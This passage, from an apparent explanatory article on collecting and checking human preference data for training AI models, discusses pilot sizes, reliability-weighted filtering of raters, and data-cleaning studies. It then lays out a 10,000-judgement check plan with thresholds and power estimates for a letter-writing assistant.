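Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the size of the majority. In one example, 56% of 50 judgements favour one model, which implies that a full study needs 731 judgements for 90% power. But the true figure could plausibly be from 42% to 70%, so the pilot can rule out a very large majority but can't reliably show whether the study needs 700 judgements or several thousand. It would be safer to decide in advance the smallest majority that would affect the developer's decision, and to plan a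 study large enough to detect it.

### Does removing inconsistent raters improve the model?

Nobody seems to have shown that removing raters who contradict themselves on repeated comparisons improves the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave this question open.

There is better evidence for a related method. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate raters' reliability from how well they agree with others. Their method works like this:

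1. Estimate which response is better in each pair, or whether the pair is a tie.
2. Use those estimates to calculate how often each rater is right.
3. Estimate the better responses again, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeat until the estimates settle.
4. Remove the ties and train mainly on pairs where reliable raters agree.

With the MultiPref data, this raised a small Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most other combinations of models, datasets and training methods also improved, but a Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Removing only the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave smaller and less consistent gains.

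The method can treat an unusual preference as a sign of unreliability. If 30% of raters always want short answers and the rest want long ones, it may give the 30% less weight even though they never contradict themselves. Some of the gain may also come from removing difficult pairs instead of identifying bad raters, since the share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. The method even helped on a second dataset that doesn't identify its raters, where each judgement's position in the record stood in for the rater's identity. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and language models judged their responses.

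*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data. These methods use AI judges, reward models or simple rules to find suspicious labels, then remove or reverse them. An AI judge may catch obvious mistakes, but it may also remove human choices simply because they differ from its own. To test the filtering, a developer should train one model on the filtered data and another on an equally large random sample of the original data, then ask target users to compare the two models.

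### A plan for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a company wants to train an assistant that helps people write letters and fill in forms. It has a budget of 10,000 judgements, and its target population is people who need to write a letter or fill in a form this month. It wants to know which response these people would choose if they had to use it, and whether that response works.

The company could divide the budget as follows. All the thresholds are illustrative.

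| Part of the dataset | Judgements | Threshold | Decision if the result crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forced choices, in random order | 4,800 (48%) | The response on the left wins less than 48% or more than 52% of the time | Change the layout and include position in the reward model's formula |
| Second judgements of the same pairs, half by target users and half by other raters | 1,000 (10%) | Raters agree with users at least 6 points less than with each other | Check both groups' consistency, then recruit more users or give raters more information |
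| Repeats after a week, 400 by raters and 200 by users, half with the order swapped | 600 (6%) | Raters' repeat agreement is below 68%, or swapping lowers agreement by at least 7 points | Simplify the task or fix the layout, then test again |
| Repeats with reworded prompts, half with the order swapped | 400 (4%) | Agreement is at least 6 points lower than in raters' plain repeats | Clarify the instructions and use several wordings |
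| Choices with a tie option | 1,000 (10%) | Longer responses win at least 4 points less often than in forced choices, not counting ties | Ask all raters whether they had a real preference |
| Factorial test of correctness and length | 600 (6%) | The longer response wins at least 56% of pairs that differ in length | Show raters any factual errors and test again |
| Users' choices about their own jobs, half of them consequential | 800 (8%) | The less demanding plan wins at least 7 points more often when the choice counts | Collect more consequential choices and give the ordinary ones less weight |
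| Forced choices on users' real requests, with a later outcome | 800 (8%) | Winning responses succeed less than 7 points more often than losing ones | Don't use raters' choices alone to train for this kind of request |

For the last check, raters compare two responses to each user's request, and the company randomly picks which one the user receives. A month later, it asks the user whether the letter or form achieved its purpose. Each user sees only one response, so the comparison doesn't influence how they use it. The company should limit this test to requests where either response would be safe to use.

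Some thresholds depend on the sample size. With 400 users receiving winning responses and 400 receiving losing ones, the smallest difference in success that the company could distinguish from chance is about seven points. If the true success rates are 60% for winning responses and 50% for losing ones, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the observed difference is less than seven points, the raters' choices may still be useful, but this test hasn't shown that they are.

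The factorial test is less precise than one would expect from 600 judgements, because only about half of the pairs will differ in length. It can detect a general preference for longer responses if the longer one is chosen at least about 58% of the time. Only about 75 pairs will contain two wrong responses of different lengths, so the test would detect a tendency to miss errors in longer responses only if that tendency were strong.

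The company should run the repeats, rewordings and factorial test early, while it can still change the instructions. It should also expect some false alarms. Even if a dataset had no faults, seven checks that each had a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce at least one about 30% of the time. If a result barely crosses a threshold, the company should repeat that check before replacing its raters.

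Results are more convincing when several checks indicate the same problem. Suppose longer responses win 57% of the time in the factorial test, and their win rate is 5 points lower when raters can call a tie. The company would then have good reason to think undecided raters are choosing by length. If winning responses also succeed only 2 points more often than losing ones, the company shouldn't train on these choices until it has changed the task and collected new data.

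If the dataset passes, the company can train a reward model on it, use a benchmark to rule out obvious failures, and then train the assistant. The company still needs to ask target users to compare the new assistant with the old one on their own requests. It would need about 780 more judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% majority for the new assistant, or about 2,180 if the users' swapping error is 0.2.
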